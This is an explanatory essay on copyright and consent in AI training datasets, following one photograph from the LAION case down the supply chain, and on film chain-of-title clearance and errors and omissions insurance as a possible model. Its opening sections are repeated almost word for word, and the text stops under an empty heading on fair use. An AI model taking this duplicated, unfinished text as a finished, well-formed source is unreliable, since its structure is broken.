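# Tracing consent and license rights in AI training data: can film chain of title and errors and omissions insurance serve as a model?

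## Who holds rights in a training dataset

A training dataset is the body of text, images, sound or video from which a machine-learning model learns. The people who assemble one rarely make its contents; they collect them in bulk, mostly from the web. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* quotes a picture-licensing trade group's estimate that generative models need "millions or billions of works". Somebody made each of those works, somebody else usually published it, and other people may appear in it. Any of them may have a say in how it is used. Film producers face a similar problem on a smaller scale and handle it with paperwork that insurers inspect. Whether AI developers could do the same depends on who holds rights in a dataset and how the knowledge of those rights gets lost.

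Copyright is a set of exclusive rights that the law gives to the maker of an original work, whether or not the work is registered. *Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) describes its core as the power to stop others from reproducing, distributing or publicly performing a work without permission. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written to advise the EU's Court of Justice, quotes EU law as reserving to the owner any "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Under that wording, a program that downloads a thumbnail, measures it and deletes it a second later has made a copy.

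A license is a rights holder's permission to use a work in stated ways. It usually has conditions, even when people call the work free. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the least restrictive common licenses, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, require a user to pass on the license text and the copyright notice. A user who omits them may no longer be covered by the license, in which case ordinary copyright applies.

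### One photograph, followed down the chain

A German lawsuit documents the early part of one picture's route. A photographer is suing LAION, a nonprofit association that offers a free dataset of captioned images. The facts below come mostly from the German Federal Court of Justice's summary, available in English in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). This section also assumes, for illustration, that the picture shows a recognizable woman.

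**The creator.** The photographer owns the copyright from the moment the photo is taken. The woman in the photo ordinarily owns none of it, though privacy, publicity or data-protection law may let her object to some uses of her image. If she signed a release, a written agreement to such uses, it is in the photographer's files and isn't attached to the image.

**The host site.** CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* describes a photographer who licensed a picture to a stock agency, which put it online with a watermark. The agency's terms barred access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Both the agency and the photographer therefore have reason to object to further copies. The public record is rarely more complete than this, with the picture, watermark, description and terms all on one website. But the picture is easily separated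 from the rest. Albrecht (2026), in *LG Hamburg*, reports a September 2026 ruling that pinning a photographer's picture to a Pinterest board without permission can infringe copyright. If the agency's picture were pinned to such a board, a crawler that found it there would not find the agency's terms beside it.

**The dataset compiler.** LAION started with an existing American dataset of web addresses and image descriptions rather than with the agency, and downloaded the pictures from those addresses in the second half of 2021. (Pasquale and Sun describe its usual starting point as files from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and see no sign that it asked copyright owners for permission.) Software then compared each picture with its description and discarded the poor matches. For the rest, LAION kept mainly the address and the description. The resulting dataset has 5.85 billion entries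 and contains no images. LAION copied the agency's preview image, and the photographer objected, but the dataset passes on a link and a description. Anyone who wants the photographer's name or the agency's terms has to follow the link, and the page may no longer exist.

The court record stops here. The remaining steps are typical ones, not documented ones for this picture.

Another compiler combines LAION's entries with dozens of other datasets into a merged collection, because developers prefer a single download. This compiler copies the rows and sometimes the images too. Earlier compilers then become possible objectors, since they may hold rights in the selection and arrangement of their data, and in the EU a separate right can protect the investment in a database. Each source came with its own terms, but if the merged collection has a single license label, a reader cannot tell which terms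 applied to which picture. A compiler's open license can cover only what the compiler owns, which here is a table of links.

The compiler uploads the collection to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, the main public library of datasets and models, which stores it and provides copies to anyone who asks. A photographer whose work is in the collection can send an objection to the platform as well as to the compiler. Jewitt and colleagues note that Hugging Face takes the license label from a header in the compiler's description file, so visitors see whatever license the compiler typed there.

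**The model developer.** When a dataset contains only links, every developer has to download the pictures, so the agency's preview is copied again, perhaps years later and under changed terms. The developer then trains the model on each image and its caption. In one method that the U.S. Copyright Office describes, the developer adds random noise to the image and adjusts the model until it can use the caption to help predict and remove the noise. The developer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, told the Office that it had used two billion image-caption pairs. Training produces a file of numerical weights. The photographer may object to the download and to the copies made along the way, and whether the weights themselves contain a copy is also disputed. The record released with the model is at best a list of dataset names.

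A software company builds the model into an application, either by copying the weights or by sending requests to someone else's server. A customer types a prompt and gets an image. The image usually won't resemble any particular photograph, but it might resemble this one, or the woman in it. She and the photographer could then both complain to the software company, which probably knows only the model's name.

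Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide this supply chain more finely, into eight stages, with separate ones for the later adjustment of a model and for its outputs. They treat it as a case of "many hands", where so many organizations contribute that it becomes hard to say who is responsible. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) points out that one participant's decisions can change the copyright liability of another far along the chain. The size of the datasets compounds the problem. Lee and colleagues contrast web-scale collections with MNIST, an older set of 60,000 labeled images. Researchers have documented the origin of every item in MNIST, but nobody has done this for a collection of 5.85 billion.

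### Copying without a license

An unlicensed copy may still be lawful, because every copyright system has exceptions. Two of them matter most for training data.

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists the four factors courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Courts apply these factors case by case, so a developer who relies on fair use cannot know in advance whether a court will agree.

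The EU exception is more like a rule. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive requires member states to permit copying of "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns and trends. The mining can be for commercial purposes, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*. But owners can opt their works out by expressly reserving the right "in an appropriate manner", for instance by machine-readable means for material online. A separate exception for research organizations has no opt-out.

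The Hamburg photograph case shows that the form of a written objection can determine whether it has legal effect. According to the court's own summary, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the appeal judges accepted that the ban on bots on the agency's website also counted as the photographer's reservation, but he still lost. German law requires a reservation for online works to be machine-readable, and he had not shown that a sentence in ordinary prose met that test in 2021. The judges also held that the research exception covered LAION's copying. I would not assume that the same words would fail for a copy made today, since software now reads ordinary prose far better than in 2021.

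## Who holds rights in a training dataset

A training dataset is the text, images, sound or video from which a machine-learning model learns. The people who assemble one rarely make its contents. They collect them in bulk, mostly from the web. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* quotes a picture-licensing trade group's estimate that generative models need "millions or billions of works". Each work has a creator and usually a separate publisher, and other people may appear in it. Any of them may have rights over how it is used next. Film producers face the same problem on a smaller scale and handle it with paperwork that insurers inspect. Whether AI developers could do the same depends on who holds rights in a dataset and how knowledge of those rights gets lost.

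Copyright is a set of exclusive rights that the law gives to the maker of an original work, without registration. *Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) describes its core as the power to stop others from reproducing, distributing or publicly performing a work without permission. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written by an adviser to the Court of Justice, quotes EU law as reserving to the owner any "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Even a program that downloads a thumbnail, measures it and deletes it a second later has made a copy.

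A license is a rights holder's permission to use a work in stated ways. It usually has conditions, even when people call the work free. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the least restrictive common licenses, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, require users to pass on the license text and the copyright notice. A user who omits them may no longer be covered by the license, in which case ordinary copyright applies.

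### One photograph, followed down the chain

A German lawsuit documents the early part of one picture's route. A photographer is suing LAION, a nonprofit association that gives away a dataset of captioned images. The facts come mostly from the German Federal Court of Justice's summary, available in English in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). This example adds the hypothetical detail that the picture shows a recognizable woman.

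At the start there is one image with one copyright owner, the photographer. The woman in it ordinarily owns no copyright in the picture, though privacy, publicity or data-protection law may let her object to some uses of it. If she signed a release, a written agreement to such uses, it is in the photographer's files and nothing attaches it to the image.

The photographer then licensed the picture to a stock agency, which put it online with a watermark, according to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. The agency's terms barred access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Both the photographer and the agency, which holds a copy, therefore have reason to object to further copies. The public record is about as good as it gets here, because the picture, watermark and terms are all on one website. But they are easily separated.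 Albrecht (2026), in *LG Hamburg*, reports a September 2026 ruling that pinning a photographer's picture to a Pinterest board without permission can infringe copyright. A crawler that collects a picture from such a board, without visiting the agency's website, won't find the agency's terms beside it.

LAION, the dataset compiler, started with an existing American dataset of web addresses and image descriptions rather than with the agency. Pasquale and Sun describe LAION's usual starting point as files from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and see no sign that it asked copyright owners for permission. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded the pictures from the addresses in the American dataset. It used software to compare each picture with its description, discarded the poor matches, and kept mainly the address and description for the rest. The resulting dataset has 5.85 billion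 entries and contains no images. The photographer objected to LAION's copying of the agency's preview image, but LAION passed on a link and a caption, not the image. Anyone who wants the photographer's name or the agency's terms has to follow the link, and the page may no longer be there.

The court's account ends here, and the rest of the picture's route is imagined but typical. Another compiler merges LAION's entries with dozens of other datasets, because developers prefer a single download. This compiler copies the rows and sometimes fetches the images too. Earlier compilers can now object as well, since they may hold rights in the selection and arrangement of their data, and in the EU a separate right can protect the investment in a database. Each source came with its own terms, and if the merged collection has a single license label, a reader cannot tell which terms applied to which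 picture. An open license from a compiler can cover only what the compiler owns, which in LAION's case is at most a table of links and captions.

The merged collection is uploaded to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, the main public library of datasets and models, which stores it and gives copies to anyone who asks. Rights holders can complain to the platform as well as to the uploader. Jewitt and colleagues note that Hugging Face takes the license label from a header in the uploader's description file, so visitors see whatever license the uploader typed.

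When a dataset consists of links, each model developer has to download the pictures again and so makes a new copy of the agency's preview, perhaps years later and under changed terms. In one training method that the U.S. Copyright Office describes, the developer adds random noise to the image and adjusts the model until it can predict the noise, guided by the caption, and so remove it. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, told the Office that they had used two billion image-caption pairs. Training produces a file of numerical weights. The photographer may object to the download and to any copies made during training, and lawyers dispute whether the weights contain a copy. The record released with the model is at best a list of dataset names.

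Last, a software company builds the model into an application, either by copying the weights or by sending requests to someone else's server. A customer types a prompt and gets an image. The image usually won't resemble any particular photograph, but it might resemble this one or the woman in it. If it does, she and the photographer could both complain to the software company, which knows the model's name but probably little else.

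Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the supply chain more finely, into eight stages, including separate stages for a model's later adjustment and its outputs. They call it a case of "many hands" because so many organizations contribute that it is hard to say who is responsible. According to *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), one participant's decisions can change the copyright liability of another far along the chain. Size also makes tracing harder. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast web-scale collections with MNIST, an older set of 60,000 labeled images. Researchers documented the origin of every item in MNIST, but nobody has done so for a collection of 5.85 billion items.

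### Copying without a license

Copying without a license can still be lawful, because copyright systems have exceptions. Arguments over training data rely mainly on two of them.

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. Courts apply it case by case, so a developer who relies on it has to predict how a court would rule. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists the four factors courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original.

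The EU exception is more like a rule. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive requires member states to permit copying of "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns and trends. The purpose can be commercial, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", for instance by machine-readable means for material online. A separate exception for research organizations has no opt-out.

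The German photograph case shows that the form of a record can determine whether it has legal effect. According to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's own summary, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the Hamburg appeal judges accepted that the ban on bots on the agency's website also counted as the photographer's reservation, but he still lost. German law requires a reservation for online works to be machine-readable, and he had not shown that a sentence in ordinary prose met that test in 2021. The judges also held that the research exception covered LAION's copying. The same ban might meet the machine-readability test for a copy made today, because software is now better at reading prose.

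That ruling is not final. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that at a hearing on September 3, 2026, the presiding judge of the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that the download was a copy. The remaining question is whether an exception justified it. The photographer's lawyer argued that matching one picture to one caption is not data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives December 17 as the date of their decision. In a different case, Szpunar advised the EU court in November that the exception generally covers the training of language models, though the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*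 (2026) notes that such advice does not bind the judges.

Whether copying requires permission can also depend on the country where it happens. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe Japanese law as allowing commercial copying for information analysis, while South Korea's official guidelines call for permission. A useful record would therefore have to note where the copying took place.

### Why a label is not enough

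Two legal rules turn poor records into financial risk.

Nobody can pass on rights they do not hold. If a photographer licensed a picture to an agency for magazines and advertising only, the agency cannot sell permission to train on it, even if it lists that permission on the invoice. Someone who compiles a dataset cannot create the permission either by putting an MIT license on the file. Later transfers do not fix the defect, so even an honest buyer gets no more rights than the seller had.

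Innocent reliance on a false label is generally no defense to infringement, because US copyright law does not require bad intent. For works registered in time, the Copyright Act normally sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court may reduce them to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to suspect infringement. Even at $200 each, damages for a million such works would come to $200 million. The reduction is normally unavailable if the copy the defendant had access to carried a proper copyright notice.

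German law reaches a similar result in a different way. A court can order an infringer to stop without finding fault, but damages require intent or negligence, and negligence is easy to show. The lawyer Beckmann (2026) reports a case in which a business used a song in a TikTok video although TikTok's terms excluded commercial use of it. The Frankfurt court held that anyone who wants to use another's work must carefully check that they have the right to do so, and found the business at fault. It still refused damages based on a license fee, because the rights holder had not proved what it or the industry usually charged. Insurers care about whether a business owes money as well as whether it is liable.

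Companies respond to these rules with warranties and indemnities in their contracts. A warranty is a promise that a fact is true, for example that the agency holds the rights it is selling. If the promise is false, the buyer can sue the agency for its loss. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses if a stated kind of claim arises, and depending on its wording it may cover lawyers' fees even when the claim fails. Neither one binds the photographer, who never signed it and can still sue the developer. They only determine who finally pays, and only if the company that made the promise has the money. Open licenses seldom include either promise. The MIT license, for example, supplies its material "as is", without warranty of any kind, so a photograph can pass through a chain of free datasets into an application without anyone having promised that the rights were cleared.

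### Origin, license and agreement

Asking whether a dataset is "clean" involves at least three questions: where the data came from, whether anyone licensed this use of it, and whether the people concerned agreed. The answers can differ. LAION knew the exact web address of a photograph it had copied, so the provenance was good in a narrow sense. LAION had no license and the photographer objected, but two Hamburg courts found the copying lawful.

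A license can also exist without agreement from everyone affected. The U.S. Copyright Office mentions Common Canvas, an image model that Cornell researchers trained on about 70 million pictures released under Creative Commons licenses, which are standard public permissions. The copyright owner grants these licenses, so a developer cannot tell from them whether a woman in one of the photographs knew that it was online. Even if she agreed to its use, her agreement would not replace the photographer's license.

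Film producers have to deal with all three matters before a release. They trace the rights in a film through a series of documents called the chain of title, which insurers ask to see before selling errors and omissions cover. This insurance pays for claims such as copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. Could the same combination of documents, legal review and insurance work for training data, where there are billions of works and most creators have never heard from the people using their work?

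## How a film's chain of title is proved and insured

No single document proves who owns a film, so the producer (the person or company responsible for getting it made) has to assemble the proof from contracts. Every film needs a different set. Litwak (2015) observes in *Chain of Title* that many filmmakers give these documents little thought until a distributor wants the finished film. By then, an actor who never signed a contract may be impossible to find.

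A hypothetical American film has a budget of $5 million and a script adapted from a novel published in 1960. In one scene, a woman sits in a bar while a well-known recording of a song plays. A television behind her shows thirty seconds of an older film, in which two actors talk over orchestral music.

### The novel

A producer needs the right to film a novel before using a script adapted from it. *From Script to Screen*, a 2011 handbook from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, therefore tells distributors to check that right first. Someone other than the author may hold it. Owners can divide a copyright by country, period and medium, and Litwak notes that novelists who sell film rights often keep the rights to stage plays, radio versions and print sequels. In the example, the novelist sold the film rights to a small production company in 1972, for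 the original copyright term and any renewal. The company never made the film and is now willing to sell them.

Because many projects never reach shooting, the producer first buys an option, an exclusive right to acquire the rights at an agreed price within an agreed time. WIPO's handbook describes options of 12 to 18 months, usually with at least one paid extension. It gives a sample purchase price of 2% of the film's budget, with a floor of $100,000 and a ceiling of $200,000, so the rights for a $5 million film would cost $100,000. The option fee might be a tenth of that, or $10,000, and it counts toward the purchase price. The option agreement includes the assignment, the written transfer of the rights, so the parties have nothing left to negotiate if the producer goes ahead. It also has to let her pass the rights on, because banks and distributors will want them. The seller warrants that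 it owns the rights and promises an indemnity if that turns out to be false.

The company could be wrong about the rights it warrants, so the producer also orders a copyright report. A law firm or search company checks public registers for registrations and transfers of the novel and for other uses of it, and a specialist lawyer then gives an opinion on whether the rights are clear. According to Wong's *Errors & Omissions & Rights, Oh My!*, an insurance broker's guide for documentary makers, insurers recommend tracing the work back to its original copyright owners. The search should also confirm that each transfer permits the producer to pass the material on as part of the film.

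The registers can also be incomplete or out of date, because copyright exists without registration and nobody has to update an entry when a company changes hands. The handbook describes a US entry for one film that listed as owner a company that no longer existed, and a lien held by a bank that had closed years earlier. A conglomerate had bought the company and never recorded the transfer. France has a stronger system for films. Its public film registry publishes the contracts, and registration makes them binding on third parties. In a dispute, the contract registered first generally takes priority, but the registry doesn't check whether a contract is valid.

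In the example, the report shows a break in the chain of title. The novelist died in 1980, and his daughter renewed the copyright in 1988. Under the US rules for older works, copyright in a book published in 1960 lasted 28 years, and someone then had to renew it for a second term. If the author died before then, the right to renew went to the surviving family, who did not have to honor the author's earlier sale of it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), a dispute over Alfred Hitchcock's *Rear Window*. The film was based on a short story whose author had promised the filmmakers the renewal rights but died before the renewal date. The Court held that exploiting the film during the second term could infringe the rights of a man who had bought the renewal rights from the author's estate.

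The company's US film rights therefore ran out at the end of 1988, although every signature in its files is genuine. The producer makes a new agreement with the daughter, who now holds those rights. The company's 1972 contract may still be valid in other countries, so the producer keeps a smaller deal with the company for the rest of the world. The producer also asks the company to sign a quitclaim for the United States, which transfers any rights it may have there without promising that it has any. This prevents the company from making its own claim later. Litwak advises recording transfers at the Copyright Office, and the producer files the new documents there, where the next person to search should find them. If the daughter refuses to sell, the film probably can't be made, but the producer has lost an option fee and some legal costs rather than $5 million.

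Film insurers check for this defect. A sample insurance application in WIPO's handbook cites *Stewart v. Abend* and asks how the applicant cleared the renewal rights in any literary or musical work from before 1978. Hiscox, a film insurer, requires permission from whoever the statute entitles to renew the copyright.

### The people who make the film

The script is a new copyright work, and the score, costumes and sets may be too. American producers usually put a work-for-hire clause in each person's contract, saying that the production company owns whatever that person creates for the film. Litwak explains that a producer who wrote the script herself still has to assign it to her own company, because the law treats the company as a separate owner even if she owns all of it.

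Paying an actor doesn't prove that the actor agreed to appear in the film, let alone in the trailer. According to WIPO's handbook, distributors in the United States and many other countries look for three things in contracts with actors, directors and writers: a grant of rights, permission to pass those rights on, and a waiver of the right to seek an injunction, which is a court order to stop doing something. An actor who has waived this right can still sue for money but can't block the release, which matters a great deal to a distributor that has already paid for advertising.

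Moral rights let authors claim credit for a work and object to distortions of it. In its clearance procedures, Hiscox asks for a waiver of these rights in every agreement. Authors in most of continental Europe cannot give such a waiver, so a producer who follows the procedures fully can still face claims there. The handbook gives the example of John Huston's heirs, who failed to stop a colorized version of *The Asphalt Jungle* in the United States but won in France in 1991.

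People who appear on screen without a scripted part sign a release. *Multimedia Production E&O Application* (2011), a form used by a California insurance broker, says the release should let the producer cut the material, change the order of events and add fiction. It exempts people who appear only in a crowd or briefly in the background. A signature from the person on screen may still not be enough. In *The Hangover Part II*, Warner Bros. put a copy of the boxer Mike Tyson's facial tattoo on another actor, and it argued that its agreement with Tyson allowed this. But Tyson had signed a paper leaving the rights with the tattoo artist, who sued. The judge refused to block the film's release but thought the artist had a strong case.

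### The clearance report

Film clearance also covers anything an audience might recognize on screen. WIPO's *Rights Clearance* (2026), a newer guide for independent filmmakers, explains how to find these things before shooting, when changing them is still cheap.

The work begins with an annotated script. WIPO's *Rights Clearance* recommends that the screenwriter note the source of each character, event and piece of dialogue. For a real person, the screenwriter records whether the person is alive and where the information came from. For a composite character, the screenwriter lists the people who inspired it and the traits borrowed from each. For a scene taken from a nonfiction book, the screenwriter gives the page number. These notes help a lawyer months later, when the screenwriter has left the project and nobody remembers whether a line came from a novel, a newspaper or the screenwriter's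 imagination.

A legal expert then reviews the script and writes a clearance report, which lists and assesses the elements that could lead to a claim. WIPO advises producers to start the report no later than preproduction and to update it through shooting and editing, since new material, such as a poster added by a set decorator, can appear along the way. In the example, the report lists the song, the clip and the bar's owner, a crook in the script who shares a name with a real bar owner in the same city. The writer easily fixes this last problem by changing the character's name.

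WIPO's guide gives the producer four options for each flagged element: license it, replace it, use it differently, or keep it as it is without a license. The lawyer advises, but the producer decides and bears the risk. WIPO acknowledges that the fourth option isn't rare. It considers a film without any legal risk "virtually impossible" and says that few producers could get a written license for every right their film involves.

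The song needs at least two licenses. A synchronization license, which lets the producer match the music to pictures, covers the composition (the music and lyrics) and usually comes from a music publisher. A master use license covers the particular recording and usually comes from a record label. According to WIPO's *Rights assessed during clearance*, a chapter of the same guide, a song often has several writers with different publishers, and permission from one writer is no use without permission from the others. The chapter adds that labels usually charge as much as the publishers do. If the publishers together want $100,000, the label will probably want the same, and the total of $200,000 would use up most of a music budget set at WIPO's rough figure of 5%, or $250,000.

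The producer has four options. She could license the song for festivals only, which is cheaper, provided that the contract also fixes the price of wider rights. Otherwise the owners can demand whatever they like once the film is a hit. She could commission a new song under a work-for-hire contract. She could have the woman in the bar sing a few lines herself, which would require permission from the publishers but not from the label. Or she could leave the recording in without permission and hope that nobody makes a claim. WIPO's handbook puts the chance of a claim over uncleared music at "nearly 100%". That figure is a warning from experienced practitioners rather than a statistic, but it rules out the fourth option for a famous song in a fiction film.

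Keeping an unlicensed element in a film makes more sense when viewers will barely notice it. The makers of *Bye-Bye* (1995) filmed in the harbor of Marseille with a street painting in the background, and the society representing the artist sued. A Paris appeal court ruled in 1999 that the painting was incidental, because it was in public view and appeared for only a few seconds. Documentary makers rely on copyright exceptions far more, and insurers will cover some of those uses if a lawyer vouches for them.

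The clip is harder to clear than the song because it contains other people's work and performances. The studio that owns the older film can license the footage, but WIPO's guide warns that a clip license normally leaves out the rights of the people shown and of any protected work in the frame. The handbook adds that the owner often grants only a quitclaim. That was enough from the company with the doubtful US film rights, because the producer only wanted it to give up any claim it had. But a quitclaim is poor protection when she needs to use the studio's footage, because the studio hasn't promised that it owns everything in those thirty seconds.

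So the producer repeats much of the earlier work on a smaller scale. She needs consent from the two actors or their heirs, a license for the orchestral composition and another for its recording. Hiscox expects permission from the clip's owner and from contributors such as writers, actors and musicians. The 2011 application warns that music publishers want a new license when a film reuses a clip, even though an earlier producer already paid for the music. *The Solution Application* (2015), from the insurer QBE, asks whether every person depicted has agreed and whether the producer may pass that permission on. If the heirs of one actor never answer, the simplest solution may be to shoot thirty seconds of imitation old film with actors and musicians who have signed the usual contracts, since the clip only plays on a television in the background.

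The last step is to check the film's title. Copyright doesn't protect titles, but one that makes people connect the film with someone else's work can still lead to a lawsuit. A search company produces a title report listing earlier films, books, songs and other works with the same or similar names, and a lawyer writes an opinion on whether any of them is a real conflict.

### What the policy covers

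E&O insurance covers mistakes that remain after these checks. The entertainment lawyers Beer, Levy and Rosini, in their guide for documentary makers, give the example of a filmmaker who licenses material in good faith from someone who turns out not to own it. If the copyright report had missed the daughter's renewal and she had sued after the premiere, her claim would have been of this kind. The policy would pay for lawyers and for damages or a settlement, within its limits. It also covers claims such as defamation, invasion of privacy and trademark infringement, so one policy covers claims by both the owners of works and the people depicted.

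The producer normally buys the policy, though the distributor sometimes advances the cost and recovers it from the film's income. Distributors and broadcasters usually refuse a film without written proof that the policy covers them too, as "additional insureds". The producer has already promised to indemnify them, but the producer is often a company set up to make one film, with hardly any money left once the film is finished. Beer and colleagues explain that distributors want an insurer's assets behind that promise.

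Pressure from buyers can change how an industry keeps records. In *From Script to Screen*, a 2022 successor to WIPO's handbook, Aft recalls that in 2008 most Nigerian filmmakers rarely had written contracts for music, scripts or performances. They had only a small formal export market and could earn money without proving ownership. Netflix later began buying Nigerian films, but only from sellers who could prove they held the rights. The director Kunle Afolayan, who licensed a whole catalog to Netflix, told Aft he was relieved that he had obtained the agreements during production.

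Wong gives the standard limits as $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, with a deductible of $10,000. The deductible, which insurers often call a retention, is the part of the loss the producer pays first. Beer and colleagues describe the same limits in a typical distribution contract, with a deductible of no more than $25,000 and a term of three years. The 2011 application offers limits from $1 million to $5 million and retentions from $10,000 to $100,000.

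Legal costs can use up these limits. Under the terms of the 2011 application, money spent on defense counts first toward the retention and then against the limit. If the daughter sues, the defense costs $400,000 and the case settles for $1 million, the total loss is $1.4 million. Under Wong's standard terms, the producer pays the first $10,000 and the insurer pays $1 million. The producer also pays the remaining $390,000, or the distributor does if the producer has no money.

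Policies also differ in what must happen during the policy period. An occurrence policy covers events during that period, whenever somebody sues over them, while a claims-made policy covers claims brought during it. Say the producer has three years of cover from the start of 2027, the film plays on television in 2028, and the daughter first complains in 2031. An occurrence policy would cover a claim over the 2028 broadcast, but a claims-made policy would not, because the claim came after the policy period ended. Beer and colleagues say producers generally prefer an occurrence policy that includes the first several years after release.

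The California broker sells both occurrence and claims-made policies, but not every film can get an occurrence policy. According to *Multimedia Production E&O (Occurrence Basis)*, the broker declines productions that involve animation, hidden cameras or pranks, among other things, and refers them to the policy described in *Multimedia Production E&O (Claims Made Basis)*. Both policies require an applicant with no prior losses, and both offer an extension of up to seven years, called a rights period endorsement.

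The policy covers inadvertent mistakes, so it typically excludes fraud and willful violations of the law. It also excludes most breaches of contract, such as a producer's failure to pay the novelist's daughter the second installment of her fee. Beer and colleagues list patent infringement, unfair competition and consumer fraud among the other usual exclusions, and note that a soundtrack album needs separate cover. The broker's policies exclude claims over the title unless the insurer has approved a title report. If someone complains before the producer buys insurance, the policy will probably exclude that person's claims by name or description, so waiting until the film is finished is risky.

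### What the applicant declares, and who checks it

An E&O application is a long questionnaire about the work described above. QBE asks whether the chain of title has any "ambiguities, gaps or problems," whether somebody has investigated it back to the original owners, and whether writers and other contributors have given written warranties and indemnities. It also asks whether anyone has refused the producer a license or release after negotiations. A producer might otherwise prefer not to disclose a refusal, since it means a rights holder knows about the film and has already said no. The 2011 application includes questions about claims in the past five years, living and dead people in the film, and which legal problems the applicant has screened for.

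Insurers attach a list of clearance procedures to these forms. Besides the requirements on renewals, clips and moral rights, Hiscox's twelve-point list requires the producer to trace and clear the origin of every work the film is based on, and to get written agreements from the owners of all material used. Contracts must cover every medium and market, and the producer must be able to assign the rights or license them to others. The producer must clear DVD extras in the same way as the film. If the producer has received an unsolicited script with a similar story, the insurer wants a procedure for dealing with it and, where appropriate, a quitclaim from the sender. The producer must also report any new problem as soon as it arises.

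Hiscox assigns these duties to "you and your attorneys". The 2011 application also makes the applicant responsible. The applicant agrees to use best efforts to find out what the law protects and to obtain the necessary rights, and a representative signs a statement that the answers are true to the best of his or her knowledge after reasonable inquiry. In the sample form in WIPO's handbook, which came from a British solicitor, the producer's lawyers sign as well. They state that they believe the answers are correct and will use their best efforts to see that the producer follows the procedures.

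It is less clear how much the insurer checks for itself. According to WIPO's handbook, the insurer reviews the same licenses as a careful distributor would, and the insurer or broker watches the film before accepting it. The 2011 application suggests a lighter check. It requires the completed form, a budget summary, a detailed synopsis and, for title cover, the title report. It requires licensing agreements only if the producer wants to insure merchandise, so an insurer working from that list could cover the example film without seeing the daughter's contract. An applicant can even answer "None" when asked what kind of media lawyer it uses, although Beer and colleagues say that applications generally require a named lawyer and an opinion letter on the title and any fair use.

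The short timetable also suggests that the insurer relies mainly on the producer's answers and on reports from lawyers and search companies. Wong allows at least three to five days to arrange cover, and longer if there are unresolved clearances. Beer and colleagues say that a lawyer for the insurer reviews the application and the opinion letter, and that the process usually takes a week or two. That is enough time to read a file and ask questions about it, but hardly enough to discover a problem such as a novelist's death eight years before a renewal date. Practice surely varies with the film's size and the nature of the risk.

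The producer has a strong reason to answer carefully. The 2011 application becomes part of the policy, and any "misrepresentation, omission, concealment or incorrect statement of a material fact" gives the insurer grounds to rescind the policy, cancelling it as if it had never existed. A producer who knew about the daughter's renewal and ticked the box for a clean chain of title could lose the cover when she sued. The wording is broad enough to include honest errors, but the applicant vouches for its answers only to the best of its knowledge, and state insurance law may protect an applicant who makes an honest error.

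According to WIPO's handbook, distributors worry less about doing their own checks once a film has E&O insurance. This saves everyone money, but they may all be relying on one search report and one lawyer's reading of it.

There is little public evidence on how well this system works. Beer and colleagues put the premium for a typical three-year policy, with limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million total, at "$2,500 or more", depending on the subject and on how much unlicensed material the film contains. Their guide is undated, so the figure may be out of date. A $2,500 premium is 0.25% of the per-claim limit, so an insurer charging it must expect very few large losses from well-documented films. *Quick, I just got a distribution deal; I need Errors & Omissions*, an earlier article by a broker for the International Documentary Association, reports that record losses and defense costs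 had raised premiums substantially, but does not say by how much. Insurers do not appear to publish how many insured films draw a claim, or how many of those claims come from a broken chain of title rather than from other causes, such as a complaint by someone shown in a documentary.

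## Insuring a use that has no license: fair use in documentaries and in AI training

A fiction producer can replace a song or rename a character before shooting. Someone filming a real family at home can't choose what is on their television, and a film that criticizes music videos has to show some. Fair use may allow both films to show this material without a license, but until about 2007 American insurers seldom accepted fair use in place of a license. They then began to cover unlicensed clips if a lawyer vouched that the use was fair. This coverage is the closest precedent in film for an AI developer who trains on works it hasn't licensed.

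### How insurers came to accept fair use

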